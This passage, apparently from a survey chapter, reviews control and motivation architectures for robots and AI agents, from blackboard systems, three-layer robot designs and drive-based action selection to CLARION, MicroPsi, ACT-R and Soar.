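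### BB1 and the choice of what to think about

Hearsay-II's scheduler used a fixed formula, with settings that the team adjusted by watching training runs. In 1985 Barbara Hayes-Roth, at Stanford, proposed treating the choice of the next step as a problem in its own right, with its own blackboard. *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture* (Johnson and Hayes-Roth, 1987) describes the resulting system, BB1. Domain knowledge sources work on the task on one blackboard, while control knowledge sources write a plan for the system's own reasoning on another. On each cycle, BB1 carries out the chosen action, rates all waiting actions against the current control plan, and picks the one with the highest rating. A control action can change the plan, and therefore how BB1 rates all other actions on the next cycle.

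One example is PROTEAN, a BB1 program that works out the three-dimensional shape of a protein. On cycle 27 its plan favoured "yoking" helix 2 to helix 3, which was rated 196, but this action could not run yet because helix 3 had no anchor. PROTEAN therefore took the best action available, anchoring helix 2, which was rated only 92. This left helix 2 with too many possible positions to manage.

Two control knowledge sources then added temporary priorities to the plan, one to narrow down the positions of helix 2 and the other to anchor helix 3. PROTEAN anchored helix 3 on cycle 30 and narrowed down helix 2 on cycle 32, and BB1 removed each priority once it was met. The yoking action then ran on cycle 34. The priority to anchor helix 3 was a subgoal that the system derived by reasoning backwards from an action it could not yet run. Johnson and Hayes-Roth had also designed, but not yet built,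 a more deliberate version that would start from an important aim that no available action served.

All this planning takes time, and speed was the standard complaint against blackboards. Dodhiawala, Jagannathan and colleagues report in *The First Workshop on Blackboard Systems* that some critics in 1987 considered them too slow for real-time work and others too slow to be useful at all. At the same meeting, Alan Garvey presented experiments showing that control reasoning in PROTEAN saved more time than it took. That is good evidence for one program, but PROTEAN worked on a protein structure that did not change while the program ran, so it did not face the demands of real-time work. Some mobile robots did use blackboards, including an outdoor robot at Carnegie-Mellon whose CODGER system used one to pass messages between subsystems and keep them synchronised.

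### Ranking thoughts is not the same as having needs

BB1's control plan somewhat resembles motivation, because its priorities change while the program runs, compete with one another and disappear once satisfied. But these priorities rank steps of reasoning, and they all serve a task that comes from outside the program. PROTEAN, for example, starts by posting the strategy of assembling a protein model, and it has no other goal that could compete with this one.

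Credibility ratings don't supply needs either, because they measure only how likely a hypothesis is to be true, and the robot also needs a measure of how much it matters. Suppose the home robot's blackboard holds two hypotheses, "the cup is on the shelf" with a rating of 90 and "someone is about to step into the path" with a rating of 20. A scheduler that follows the most credible hypothesis will work on the cup. The robot should check the hallway first, because a one-in-five chance of hitting a person matters more than a cup that is almost certainly on the shelf. In BB1, a designer could write a control knowledge source that raises the priority of the hallway, or of the charger as the battery runs down, but the designer has to specify the need behind that priority.

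### Teams of language models

Researchers have returned to blackboards to coordinate several language models, each with its own role, on one problem. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes a design in which a control unit chooses which agents act next. Each chosen agent receives the entire blackboard as its prompt and writes its answer back to it. The control unit is also a language model, whereas Hearsay-II used numerical priorities to choose what ran next.

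The paper presents its system as the first blackboard-based team of language models, but whether it was first depends on how a blackboard system is defined. *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey that appeared five months earlier, already counts MetaGPT as one because its software-writing agents post code and status updates to a central store. For the researchers at the 1987 workshop, a blackboard system also needed a mechanism that uses knowledge to choose which specialist runs next. *ARIADNE* (2026), which uses a blackboard to guide a search for solutions to programming-contest problems, also distinguishes a blackboard from plain shared memory, on the grounds that a blackboard builds up hypotheses, constraints and partial results for every agent to use. *ARIADNE* cites work in which writing intermediate reasoning on a blackboard kept information from being scattered among the agents.

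Giving every agent the whole blackboard has a cost that Hearsay-II avoided. Its knowledge sources started from the particular hypotheses that had triggered them and usually looked only at what was nearby. If n agents take turns and each adds an entry of L tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the total they read is

L · n(n − 1) / 2

If each entry is 500 tokens long, 20 turns require 95,000 tokens of reading and 40 turns require 390,000. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the reading, unless something trims the blackboard.

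A shared store also spreads mistakes. *Beyond Self-Talk* warns of bottlenecks, misinformation and malicious inputs, and calls for control over who may write what. Hearsay-II had a partial defence against accidental errors, because it kept competing hypotheses side by side and used later evidence to choose between them, as it did with "Reddy" and "any". This defence works when the evidence is independent. If one agent posts a false statement and three others repeat it after reading the blackboard, the statement appears to have four sources when it has only one.

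## Three-layer robots, divided by speed and memory

By 1990, subsumption robots could move quickly but did only one job each, while planners could handle many jobs but were too slow to drive a robot. One early improvement on Brooks's scheme was Tooth, a 30-centimetre robot that looked for styrofoam coffee cups, gripped them and carried them to a light bulb. Rocky III did similar work outdoors a year later. In both robots, higher layers gave lower ones input or advice instead of overriding them. Gat reports that both ran dozens of trials without failing, unlike Herbert, which had a harder job. But giving either robot a new task meant rewriting its control program.

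Three groups then arrived at much the same solution, with a slow planner above fast feedback loops and a middle layer connecting them. Gat, whose version was ATLANTIS, calls these parts the control layer, the sequencer and the deliberator. Connell (1992), in *SSS*, applied another version to robot navigation. Bonasso (1991), in *Integrating Reaction Plans and Layered Competences Through Synchronous Control*, tried a third on two land robots and one undersea robot. That group's later design became known as 3T, for its three tiers.

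### What each layer may remember

Gat bases the division on internal state, the information a program stores from one moment to the next. Stored models and plans go out of date. Brooks's remedy is to store as little as possible, but this leaves the robot dependent on its current sensor readings. A sonar pulse that hits a smooth wall at an angle bounces away instead of returning, so the sensor no longer detects the wall. A robot that detected the wall a second ago would do better to assume it is still there.

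Each layer in the three-layer design has a different kind of state. The cycle times below are for 3T and come from *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent Reactive Agents* (Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, 1997).

| Layer | What it stores | Typical work | Cycle time in 3T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control layer | Nothing that lasts | Following a wall, avoiding obstacles | Milliseconds |
| Sequencer | Memories of the past | Choosing the next behaviour, trying another method after a failure | Tenths of a second |
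| Deliberator | Predictions about the future | Planning a route, scheduling tasks | Seconds to tens of seconds |

Predictions can also turn out wrong, so the deliberator should plan only with facts that are likely to stay true. The home robot can safely plan on the kitchen being past the hallway, but not on the position of each person in the hallway.

### Rules for the control layer

Gat sets rules for the code in the control layer. Each pass through a feedback loop must stay within fixed limits on time and memory that are low enough to keep the robot's motion stable. Stored information should expire after a set time, which limits how long an error can last. A small change in a stored value should produce only a small change in the output, because the sequencer handles abrupt switches between behaviours.

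The remaining rule, cognizant failure, is that a behaviour must detect when it has failed. *Integrating Planning and Reacting in a Heterogeneous Asynchronous Architecture* credits the idea to James Firby's 1989 thesis and argues that a navigation routine that detects its failures is much easier to write than one that never fails. Once the robot detects a failure, the sequencer can try something else.

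Some arithmetic shows how much this can help. If a stage of a task succeeds with probability p, the robot notices a failure with probability d, and it gets one more try, the stage succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p) · d · p

If each stage of a five-stage errand like Herbert's works nine times in ten, the whole errand succeeds 59 percent of the time. Noticing every failure and retrying that stage once raises this to 95 percent, and noticing only half of the failures raises it to 75 percent. This assumes that the second try is as likely to work as the first, which is not true if the robot has broken the cup.

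### The sequencer and its library of methods

The usual sequencer was Firby's system of reactive action packages, or RAPs. *An Investigation into Reactive Planning in Complex Domains* (Firby, 1987) describes a RAP as an independent entity that pursues a goal in competition with many others. Each RAP contains a test for success, one or more methods, and the circumstances that suit each method.

*Integrating Deliberative Planning in a Robot Architecture* (Elsaesser and Slack, 1994) gives a reactive action package (RAP) for opening a door. If the door is unlocked, the robot grasps the handle, turns the knob and pulls. If the door is locked, it picks up a sledgehammer and pounds until the door is no longer closed. A conventional planner of the time would have struggled with the second method, because it had to list every step in advance and nobody knows how many blows a door will take. The RAP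 only needs to keep checking the door. The RAP system does not search for new solutions, so if its library has no method for a task, it reports a failure.

A sequencer also has to keep parallel tasks from interfering with one another. In ATLANTIS, each activity lists the resources it needs, and the sequencer never runs two activities that need the same resource at the same time. When something interrupts an activity, a clean-up routine switches off its behaviours and releases its resources.

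### Who calls the planner

ATLANTIS and 3T differ in which layer is in charge. In ATLANTIS, the sequencer starts the deliberator, can stop it before it finishes, and treats its plans as advice. In 3T, the planner turns a person's goals into a list of tasks, passes them to the sequencer, and monitors the results.

In an outdoor test of ATLANTIS, the Mars rover prototype Robbie drove about 40 metres at two metres a minute. It had three goals and no map. Its first plan was to visit B, then A, then C, but on the way to A its cameras detected obstacles that made C easier to reach. The deliberator, which had kept running while the robot drove, recommended going to C first, and the sequencer switched to that order.

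Bonasso and colleagues tested 3T on a simulated space-station repair robot whose parts users could break during a run. When an attachment point failed, the sequencer picked another from a list. If the new point also suited the next job, the planner dropped the move it had scheduled. When an arm failed, the sequencer switched to the other arm and the planner reassigned later tasks. After enough failures, the planner abandoned the whole plan and sent the robot back to its dock.

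Treating plans as advice lets the robot keep working when the planner is slow or missing. *Integrating Planning and Reacting* reports that ATLANTIS can still control a robot with the deliberator removed. It contrasts this with SSS, where the top layer is part of the control loop and a special table has to bypass it when speed matters. Bryson also prefers putting the middle layer in charge, because the computation needed to search for a plan grows exponentially with the number of possible behaviours. The 3T arrangement makes it easier to coordinate a day's work across several sites and arms. The two arrangements can be combined, since RAPs can query a planner and the ATLANTIS sequencer can request a complete plan.

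### Alfred at the 1993 robot contest

Gat's most detailed example is Alfred, a cylinder 30 centimetres across with twelve sonars and no camera. It ran a version of ATLANTIS at the 1993 contest of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Its control layer divided the space in front of the robot into a near zone and a far zone, and constantly applied the first of these rules that fitted:

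1. After a collision while moving forwards, back up slowly for a few seconds.
2. After a collision while moving backwards, stop for a few seconds.
3. If there is an obstacle in the near zone, stop.
4. If there is an obstacle in the far zone, slow down.
5. Otherwise, speed up gradually to the maximum.

Alfred slowed after a single echo but returned to full speed only after a series of clear readings. It therefore moved slowly through clutter even when many echoes failed to return. These rules ran regardless of which behaviour the sequencer had chosen.

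A separate rule handled steering. If the far zone was blocked only on the left, Alfred turned slowly to the right, and vice versa. If an obstacle was dead ahead, the rule produced no turn, because the control layer had no information for choosing a side. The sequencer made that choice. In the first event, it turned Alfred a little one way, then the other, widening the angle each time until Alfred could move forwards.

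That event required each robot to leave a furnished office by whichever of three doors opened, then cross an area scattered with boxes. Alfred wandered for a minute to estimate its position from the furthest points it reached, then tried the doors in turn. It came second without needing to plan. The winner, from Stanford, had a similar layered design and better sensors.

In the second event, the robot had an accurate map of a maze but did not know where in the maze it was. It had to find a coffeepot and deliver it. Alfred located itself in four steps:

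1. It drove up to the nearest object and tried to follow its surface for two metres, to check that it was a wall and not a box.
2. It followed the wall and recorded each left or right turn.
3. After each turn, the deliberator compared the sequence with the shapes of the walls on the map.
4. When only one place on the map fitted, Alfred knew where it was.

For example, if one set of walls gives the turns left, left, right and another gives left, left, left, only the third turn distinguishes them. Alfred then searched the places where the coffeepot might be and drove to the delivery point.

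Alfred was the only robot to complete this event, and one person had written all its contest-specific code in three days. But it had no sensor that could detect a coffeepot, so the organisers allowed it to receive a signal when it was close. A software bug blocked the signal, and a person had to step in. Carnegie Mellon's robot had also worked out where it was before a bug crashed its path planner. The contest is good evidence that one programmer can quickly build a capable robot this way, but it can't show that three layers work better than two.

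Gat considers the simplicity of Alfred's deliberator the most interesting result. The deliberator used exhaustive search for both matching and route planning, which was practical only because the maze was small. The layers below had reduced a stream of unreliable sonar readings to a short list of turns, so simple search was enough.

### Is three the right number?

Elsaesser and Slack call the three parts "necessary and sufficient", but they leave open which tasks need planning and which need only the lower layers. Gat makes a weaker claim, basing the guidelines on the observation that algorithms that worked on robots tended to fall into three groups. "Fast" and "slow" depend on how quickly the surroundings change, so the control layer could contain a planner if the world changed slowly enough.

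The agreement among the three groups is weaker evidence than it seems. Gat built the ATLANTIS sequencer on Firby's RAPs, which Bonasso's group later adopted too, and Gat traces the earliest description of the design to Firby's thesis. Bonasso and colleagues, who include both Gat and Firby, write that ATLANTIS and 3T grew out of the same work. SSS has separate origins, but it divides the work differently. Its bottom layer consists of ordinary motor-control loops and its middle layer of subsumption behaviours. Alfred also had a motor-control loop, beneath what Gat calls the control layer, so Connell's way of counting would give it four layers.

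Alfred's code also crossed the boundaries between layers. Gat would have preferred to handle collisions in the sequencer, but the control layer handled them because it could back the robot away sooner. Alfred detected a collision by the rise in its motor current, when the drive was already under strain, and stopping would not have relieved it. The wall-following behaviour stored its last good distance reading and ignored any that were much longer. The routine for choosing a side at an obstacle was written in the control layer's language, although by Gat's rules it belonged in the sequencer.

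Bonasso and colleagues use four tests to decide which layer handles part of a task: how fast it must run, how much data it needs, which layer already has suitable tools, and whether a person will need to change it during operation. None of these tests concerns memory. Under the data test, a routine that needs a whole camera image goes in the bottom layer because the link to the sequencer carries only brief signals. These are sensible engineering reasons, but different hardware could change the boundaries between layers.

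Some robots worked well with only two layers and no planner. Chip, a robot at the University of Chicago, picked up hundreds of pieces of trash over many trials. Another 3T robot searched a NASA laboratory for people in coloured shirts for 30 to 40 minutes. Planning was more useful to a robot that navigated an office building to meet deadlines, because it could determine that a detour round a blocked hallway would take too long, then give up and report back. None of these projects ran the same task with and without the planner.

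Bryson suspects that two or three layers are too few, and suggests adding modules such as an emotional system. Hexmoor and Kortenkamp (1995), in *Issues on building software for hardware agents*, accept three layers but say much about the middle one was still unknown. Nobody had a general method for turning fast sensor data into symbols a planner could use, or for keeping layers in step when they ran at very different speeds. They also note that most designers ran their fast loops as quickly as possible and hoped that was enough. For example, 3T could request that a behaviour run at a certain rate but could not enforce that rate.

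### Goals from outside

None of the three layers sets the robot's goals. In 3T, a human supervisor supplies them, and Alfred's came from the contest rules. The sequencer can select a way to open a door, and the deliberator can schedule when to go through it, but the goal that requires going through the door comes from outside both layers.

A simulated version of Robbie came closest to managing a need of its own. Its programmers gave it three tasks: photographing moving "martians", delivering rock samples and keeping itself refuelled. In one run, after the robot had collected green and blue rocks, the planner calculated that it could not collect the red ones and still get home safely, and advised refuelling first. For the home robot, this is better than a fixed battery threshold because it accounts for the energy the next errand will use.

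But the planner treated fuel as a limit on its plans, and no signal grew stronger as the tank emptied. The forecast also depended on the one layer that ATLANTIS could run without. If the planner crashed, the rover could keep driving and avoiding rocks until it ran out of fuel, unless a programmer had also put a fuel check in a lower layer.

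## Motivation and the choice between competing drives

The simulated rover could work out that it needed fuel only by running its planner. A motivation system tracks such needs continuously. It takes in the condition of the body and the state of the surroundings, and gives each goal a strength that rises and falls while the agent runs. In *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher order behavior*, Murayama and Jach give a common psychological definition, that motivation energizes and directs behaviour, but in their subtitle they describe it as a black box that needs unpacking. Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2026) add that verbal theories often predict only that one thing will rise with another, not by how much. A programmer has to specify these amounts to build a motivation system.

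Motivation differs from a goal, which is a specific target such as reaching the charger. Wilson, Helie and Sun, in *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, point out that several drives can be active at once while an agent pursues one goal at a time. The home robot can learn from reward that charging is useful, but Cos, Canamero and colleagues (2013) argue that reward learning alone may not be enough when an agent has to balance several needs. Emotion is broader than motivation, and Sun, Wilson and Lynch (2015), in *Emotion*, treat it as founded on motivation but also involving action and many other processes. Motivation changes the ranking of behaviours as the battery drains, unlike a fixed priority such as the order of layers in a subsumption robot.

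### Needs of different kinds

Tyrrell (1992), in *Defining the Action Selection Problem*, blames slow progress in the field on designers who treated all needs alike. Hunger depends on both an internal level and the food in sight, and it is seldom urgent. Escape from a predator depends only on external conditions and is urgent. Sleep depends on the time of day. Avoiding a cliff rules out moving in one direction but leaves the animal free to do anything else. The home robot's need to recharge resembles hunger, and its need to avoid the person in the hallway resembles avoiding the cliff.

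The simplest mechanism is the drive model, associated with the psychologist Clark Hull. It computes one number for each need, picks the need with the highest number, and then looks for an action that serves it. If the numbers depend only on internal levels, the animal may dither. An animal equally short of food and water eats a little, becomes thirstier than it is hungry, walks to the water, drinks a little and walks back. If nearby food also raises the number for hunger, the animal keeps eating for longer.

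### Tinbergen's hierarchy of instincts

The ethologist Niko Tinbergen proposed a more elaborate scheme in 1950 and 1951. It places broad instincts such as reproduction at the top, narrower ones such as fighting below them, and single acts at the bottom. Hormones and other internal signals activate the top level. Blocks stop this activation from passing down until the right outside stimulus removes each one. In a male stickleback, for example, the sight of a rival in its territory lets activation pass from the centre for fighting to particular ways of fighting. Centres on the same level suppress one another, so usually one is selected at each level before selection begins at the next.

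Tinbergen called his hierarchical model a working hypothesis. Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, found it too vague to program and built a generic strict hierarchy instead. Any such hierarchy has what Tyrrell calls a sensory bottleneck. To choose sensibly between feeding and drinking, the top level needs information about whether food or water is within reach, so nearly all the information that the lower levels use has to reach the top as well.

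### Maes's spreading activation

Pattie Maes replaced the hierarchy with a network in which each behaviour is a node. Each node lists the conditions that must hold before it can run, those it will probably make true, and those it will probably make false. For example, "drink" requires water within reach, and "approach water" brings water within reach. Thirst feeds activation into "drink". If there is no water within reach, "drink" passes some of its activation back to "approach water". The surroundings also activate any node whose conditions they meet, and each node inhibits others that would undo its conditions.

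At each step, the network runs the most active node whose conditions are all met and whose activation exceeds a threshold. If no node qualifies, the threshold drops by 10 percent and activation spreads again. The animal can therefore walk to water and drink without a planner.

Tyrrell found two faults in this design. Its sensors report only true or false, so a faint trace of food and a large meal close by can produce the same signal. The network also has trouble dividing activation fairly. A step towards a place with both food and water should get credit for two needs, and a step that two feeding behaviours favour should get credit for only one, but the network's rules cannot distinguish these cases.

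### Free-flow hierarchies

In 1989, partly in response to Brooks, the roboticists Rosenblatt and Payton kept the hierarchy but restricted selection to the actions at its lowest level, because the body can carry out only one at a time. Every node stays active and passes positive or negative preferences to the nodes below it. Tyrrell calls this a free-flow hierarchy.

Suppose an animal has food to its north, water to its east and a predator to its west.

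| Drive | Preference for north | Preference for east |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 0.6 | 0 |
| Thirst | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fear | 0 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 |

If an animal's strongest drive is hunger, and food lies to the north, a winner-take-all mechanism sends it north. A free-flow hierarchy adds up the preferences from all drives for each direction. If east serves two needs and totals 0.8, while north totals 0.6, the animal goes east. Preferences against an action also count. If a cliff to the east contributed −0.3, the total for east would fall to 0.5 and the animal would go north.

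Plain addition can mislead, though. Seen food, remembered food and the urge to explore for food may all favour north, but they express the same hunger, and adding them counts it three times. Adding preferences from different drives can also promise too much, since something may interrupt the animal before it has satisfied them all. Tyrrell therefore used a compromise between the sum of the preferences and the largest one. If the sum has weight w and the largest preference has weight 1 − w, east scores

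0.8w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 0.3w

North scores 0.6 either way, so east scores higher only if w is more than one third. The choice of direction depends on the combining rule as well as on the drives.

Tyrrell also cites the ethologist Konrad Lorenz's observations as evidence that a drive stays active in real animals even when it loses the competition. When a certain cichlid fish threatens a neighbour, its tail pushes it forwards while its front fins row backwards, harder and harder as it moves into the neighbour's territory. This supports the idea that both drives reach the muscles, but it is less clear that the mixture helps the fish.

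### Tyrrell's simulated animal

Tyrrell tested these mechanisms for choosing between drives on a simulated small male animal. It had to find food and water, keep its temperature steady, groom, avoid predators and hazards, return to its den at night, and mate. Its score was the number of times it mated before it died. Each mechanism ran about 1,650 times in each of four worlds: a standard one and three with altered perception, navigation or movement.

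| Mechanism | How it chooses | Score in standard world | Average of four worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended free-flow hierarchy | Combines preferences and decides only among actions | 8.09 | 8.31 |
| Drive model | Strongest need wins, then picks an action | 6.44 | 6.23 |
| Strict hierarchy | One winner at every level | 6.69 | 6.11 |
| Lorenz's hydraulic model | Each need builds up like water in a tank | 2.39 | 2.71 |
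| Maes's network | Activation spreads among behaviours | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The tanks in Lorenz's model filled at a steady rate, so their levels could stop matching the animal's real shortages, for instance once it had learned where to find water. Maes's network performed worst. Tyrrell suggests this was partly because Maes had specified it so precisely that there was little room to interpret it favourably.

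Rosenblatt and Payton's design won only after substantial changes. Tyrrell's first version of it scored zero because it gave no preference to eating or mating now over walking towards something for later. Tyrrell then added penalties for delay and uncertainty, as well as the new combining rule. Tyrrell also repaired the other mechanisms but ruled out changes to their basic structure, and whether a change counts as a repair or a redesign is a matter of judgement.

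The comparison with the strict hierarchy is the most informative, because below the top level the hierarchy used the same nodes, connections and weights as the free-flow version. The main difference was that the hierarchy could not combine preferences, and it scored about a quarter lower. Even this comparison may favour free flow, because Tyrrell had tuned the weights for a mechanism that combined preferences.

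### A hierarchy that ignores most of its drives

In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Bryson put a different hierarchy, called Edmund, into the same simulator. On every cycle, Edmund goes down a short priority list and follows the first entry whose trigger condition holds. The entries, in order, are fleeing, mating, going home when it is late, looking around, using food and other resources, and sleeping. After Edmund has gone home or looked around, it skips that entry for at least five cycles so that lower ones can run. Edmund follows only one branch at a time and does not add up preferences across drives.

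Bryson began with a program that only pursued mates. The animal lived less than half a day on average but still scored slightly more than 2, well above Maes's network. Bryson then added the other behaviours and compared the finished program with Tyrrell's own code for the free-flow hierarchy, first with the original food supply and then with much less food.

| World | Edmund | Free flow | Edmund, scarce food | Free flow, scarce food |
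|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Altered perception | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Altered navigation | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Altered movement | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

Edmund won in three of the four worlds and lost in the fourth. With the original food supply, its overall lead was not statistically significant. When food was scarce, Edmund was clearly better overall, though it still lost in the world with altered movement.

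Edmund was also simpler, with 26 thresholds compared with 264 weights in the free-flow hierarchy, and Bryson estimates that its control was about ten times simpler to design. Bryson argues that ignoring some information makes a good design easier to find. But Bryson also searched for good settings in a way that Tyrrell had not, by trying random values for six thresholds in 4,400 runs and retesting the best. This raised Edmund's score by 25 percent, more than its final lead in any of the three worlds it won with the original food supply. The free-flow hierarchy might have gained from a similar search.

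This result also weakens the case for graded drives. Edmund, which has a mostly fixed order of priority with triggers and rest periods, did about as well as a system that weighs every need continuously. Tyrrell's strict hierarchy did not, so the details of a hierarchy seem to matter more than whether it selects a single branch.

### What one simulated world can show

Tyrrell treats gross failures that he could trace to a central feature of a mechanism as "fairly hard proofs" of a flaw in its design, and differences in score as weaker evidence. Bryson's results support his caution about scores. In the world with altered movement, changes to how much energy some actions used and how easily predators noticed them were enough to reverse the ranking.

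Both experiments also compare programs only with each other, so a high mating score in Tyrrell's world does not show that a real animal chooses in the same way. Bryson, Prescott and Seth (2005) treat a model as a hypothesis in *Modeling Natural Action Selection*, and they asked contributors to their workshop to compare models directly with data from living animals or people.

A different simulation tested whether motivation helps at all. Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev, in *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, let simple neural networks evolve in a row of 900 cells where grass grew. Each agent had two motivations that depended on its energy R:

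hunger = max((10,000 − R) / 10,000, 0)

urge to mate = min(R / 5,000, 1)

An agent with 2,000 units of energy would have a hunger of 0.8 and an urge to mate of 0.4. The reported examples compare a population of agents with motivations to one without them. Both died out when food was very scarce. With a moderate supply, only the population with motivations survived. With plenty of food, both survived, but the one with motivations grew larger. Its agents had evolved a second level of control that suppressed mating when energy was low.

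However, the two motivations were also the agents' only information about their own energy, so removing them left the agents unable to detect that they were starving. The experiment shows that an agent benefits from monitoring its needs, but not that a separate motivation layer works better than sending the raw energy reading to the same network.

### Drive strength in CLARION

CLARION, a cognitive architecture developed by Ron Sun and colleagues, has a separate motivational subsystem. Its basic drives include food, water, sleep and avoiding danger. It also has social drives, such as belonging and fairness, and drives that an agent acquires through experience or instruction. Wilson and colleagues give this general formula:

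drive strength = gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline

The deficit measures how far a need is from being met, and the stimulus measures how strongly the situation bears on it. The gain and baseline differ from drive to drive. For food, Wilson and colleagues use a variant:

drive strength = 0.95 × max(0.30 × deficit, stimulus × deficit)

If the home robot used this variant for its battery, a deficit of 0.8 with no charger in view would give a drive of 0.95 × 0.24, or about 0.23. With the charger in clear view (a stimulus of 0.9), the drive would be about 0.68. With a full battery, it would be zero even beside the charger. Tyrrell's work explains the 0.30 term. If the formula only multiplied stimulus by deficit, a starving animal that could see no food would have no drive to search for any. If it added them, a full animal would keep eating whenever food was near.

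*A "Rational" Framework for Self-Control* (Gomez and Sun, 2024) gives a newer version of the formula, which is just stimulus times deficit. This version loses that protection unless the stimulus also reflects the agent's internal state.

CLARION then turns drives into goals. Each drive votes for every goal in proportion to how well the goal would serve it, and CLARION adds up the votes. This resembles free flow, except that the votes are for goals and not for individual movements. Gomez and Sun choose the goal at random, with probabilities that favour stronger goals:

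p(g) = exp(s_g / τ) / Σ exp(s_k / τ)

Here s_g is the strength of goal g, the sum covers all goals k, and τ controls how random the choice is. If going east has a strength of 0.8 and going north 0.6, a τ of 0.1 gives east an 88 percent chance, while a τ of 0.8 gives it 56 percent.

Wilson and colleagues also give the current goal a bonus, so that the agent does not keep switching. *Building momentum*, a model of how people persist towards long-term goals, achieves something similar with a cost for switching. Leaving aside a term for past choices, the probability of staying with the current goal is

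1 / (1 + exp(−c − βA))

where A is that goal's lead over its best rival, β sets how much the lead matters, and c is the cost of switching. When two goals are equally good, a cost of zero gives an even chance of staying, and a cost of 2 gives 88 percent.

The evidence for CLARION's drives is less exact than its formulas. Gomez and Sun simulated an experiment in which people who had just ignored distracting words did slightly worse on memory tests, though the difference was not statistically significant. To reproduce this pattern, they made the achievement drive weaken faster in the simulated distraction group. The simulation shows that a fading drive could produce the pattern, but Gomez and Sun had built in the important difference between the groups.

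### Needs as tanks in MicroPsi

MicroPsi extends the Psi theory of the psychologist Dietrich Dörner. It treats a need as a tank that empties over time and that certain events refill. If v is how full the tank is, from 0 to 1, and ω is the weight of the need, the resulting urge is

urge = ω · (1 − v)²

With a weight of 1, a half-full tank produces an urge of 0.25, and a tank one-tenth full produces an urge of 0.81. MicroPsi calculates urgency separately, from the time left to act. A robot with plenty of charge might therefore still go to recharge if its owner were about to unplug the charger for the night.

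MicroPsi also has social needs and cognitive ones, such as competence and reducing uncertainty. Filling a tank produces a pleasure signal and draining it a pain signal, and the agent learns from both. Its reward therefore comes from its own motivation, whereas a standard reinforcement learner receives reward from outside. Emotions are patterns in how the agent thinks and acts, such as how alert it is or how narrowly it focuses. Schaat, Doblhammer and Dietrich (2014), in *A Multi-level Model of Motivations and Valuations for Cognitive Agents*, count MicroPsi and CLARION among the few architectures that deal with motivation, but object that MicroPsi's needs are all hard-wired.

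### Whether motivation can stand apart from perception

In *Hierarchical Active Inference* (2018), Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston propose that one hierarchy works out how to reach goals and another sets how much weight each goal gets. They argue for this separation with the example of a diner who wants dessert. Learning that the restaurant has a buffet today changes how the diner can get a cake, while remembering a diet changes whether the diner should want one, and either can change without the other. However, both hierarchies belong to a single process of inference, and the simulation described in the paper, a game about waiting for a better offer, does not test the separation. Vertebrate brains also divide some of this work. The hypothalamus regulates bodily needs, and the basal ganglia, according to Prescott, Montes Gonzalez and colleagues, help resolve conflicts between actions.

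Other researchers attribute motivation to more parts of the system. In *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation*, O'Reilly defines it through goals that combine desired outcomes, action plans and overall estimates of worth. *Motivation: A Valuation Systems Perspective* locates it in feedback loops for both perception and action.

Tyrrell's simulated world shows one reason why perception and motivation are difficult to separate cleanly. Tyrrell treats perception and action selection as separate tasks, and the simulator supplies the animal's perceptions. But the animal usually misperceives anything that is not right next to it unless it stops to look around, and looking competes with eating and mating for its time. Its perceptions therefore depend partly on which drive won a moment earlier.

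MicroPsi and CLARION both let drives influence perception. In MicroPsi, an urge activates related memories and directs attention towards anything that might satisfy it. In CLARION, drives help determine which inputs are strengthened or suppressed, and the filtered inputs can then feed back into the stimulus term of the drive formula. Suppose the home robot has a battery deficit of 0.8 and a faint view of the charger, which gives a stimulus of 0.4 and a drive to recharge of 0.30. If the filter raises the stimulus to 0.6, the drive rises to 0.46, although neither the battery nor the hallway has changed. If the filter also suppresses signals about the person ahead, the drive to avoid a collision weakens.

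A designer can still keep the drive weights in their own module and adjust them without rewriting the wheel controller. Yann LeCun's proposal for a separate cost module is another form of this separation. But if the drive weights also steer attention, adjusting them changes what the robot notices. Designers can limit this effect by keeping some checks outside the competition between drives. Edmund, for example, ignores most of its drives most of the time but checks for predators at the start of every cycle.

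## What cognitive architectures separate, and the evidence for it

CLARION and MicroPsi are unusual among cognitive architectures in having a motivation system. The two best-known architectures, ACT-R and Soar, have separate parts for perception, memory and motor action but none for motivation.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, estimated that there are around 300 cognitive architectures and reviewed 84 that had a working program and at least one practical use. Symbolic architectures apply if-then rules to symbols, emergent ones use networks of simple units, and hybrids combine the two. Most of the architectures begun since 2000 are hybrids.

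Architectures also differ in purpose. Some are built to model human thought, including its mistakes, and others to reason without mistakes. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes ACT-R as mainly a tool for modelling human behaviour and Soar as mainly a tool for building capable agents, though researchers have used each for both purposes.

### How ACT-R and Soar divide the work

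Both architectures have the same five main parts, and learning cannot change how they connect.

| Part | What it does | Example in the home robot |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Reports changes in the surroundings | "Person, one metre ahead" |
| Working memory | Holds the current situation and goals | "Fetching the cup, person in the way" |
| Procedural memory | Stores what to do and when | "If a person is in the way, stop" |
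| Declarative memory | Stores facts and past experiences | "Cups are in the left cupboard" |
| Motor | Turns commands into movement | Stopping the wheels |

The other parts communicate almost entirely through working memory, which resembles a blackboard. Each part has a small area there, called a buffer, for requests and results. The one exception is a direct link between perception and motor action.

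On each cycle, procedural memory compares its stored conditions with the contents of working memory and carries out a single internal action. That action might request a fact, start a movement, redirect perception or update working memory. In models of people, a cycle takes about 50 milliseconds, so three seconds of thought is about 60 cycles. Neither architecture has a module for planning or language, so both abilities have to come from long sequences of these cycles.

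In ACT-R, a step is one if-then rule, and each buffer holds only one small bundle of facts. In Soar, a step is an operator, and separate rules propose, evaluate and apply it. Soar's working memory has no size limit.

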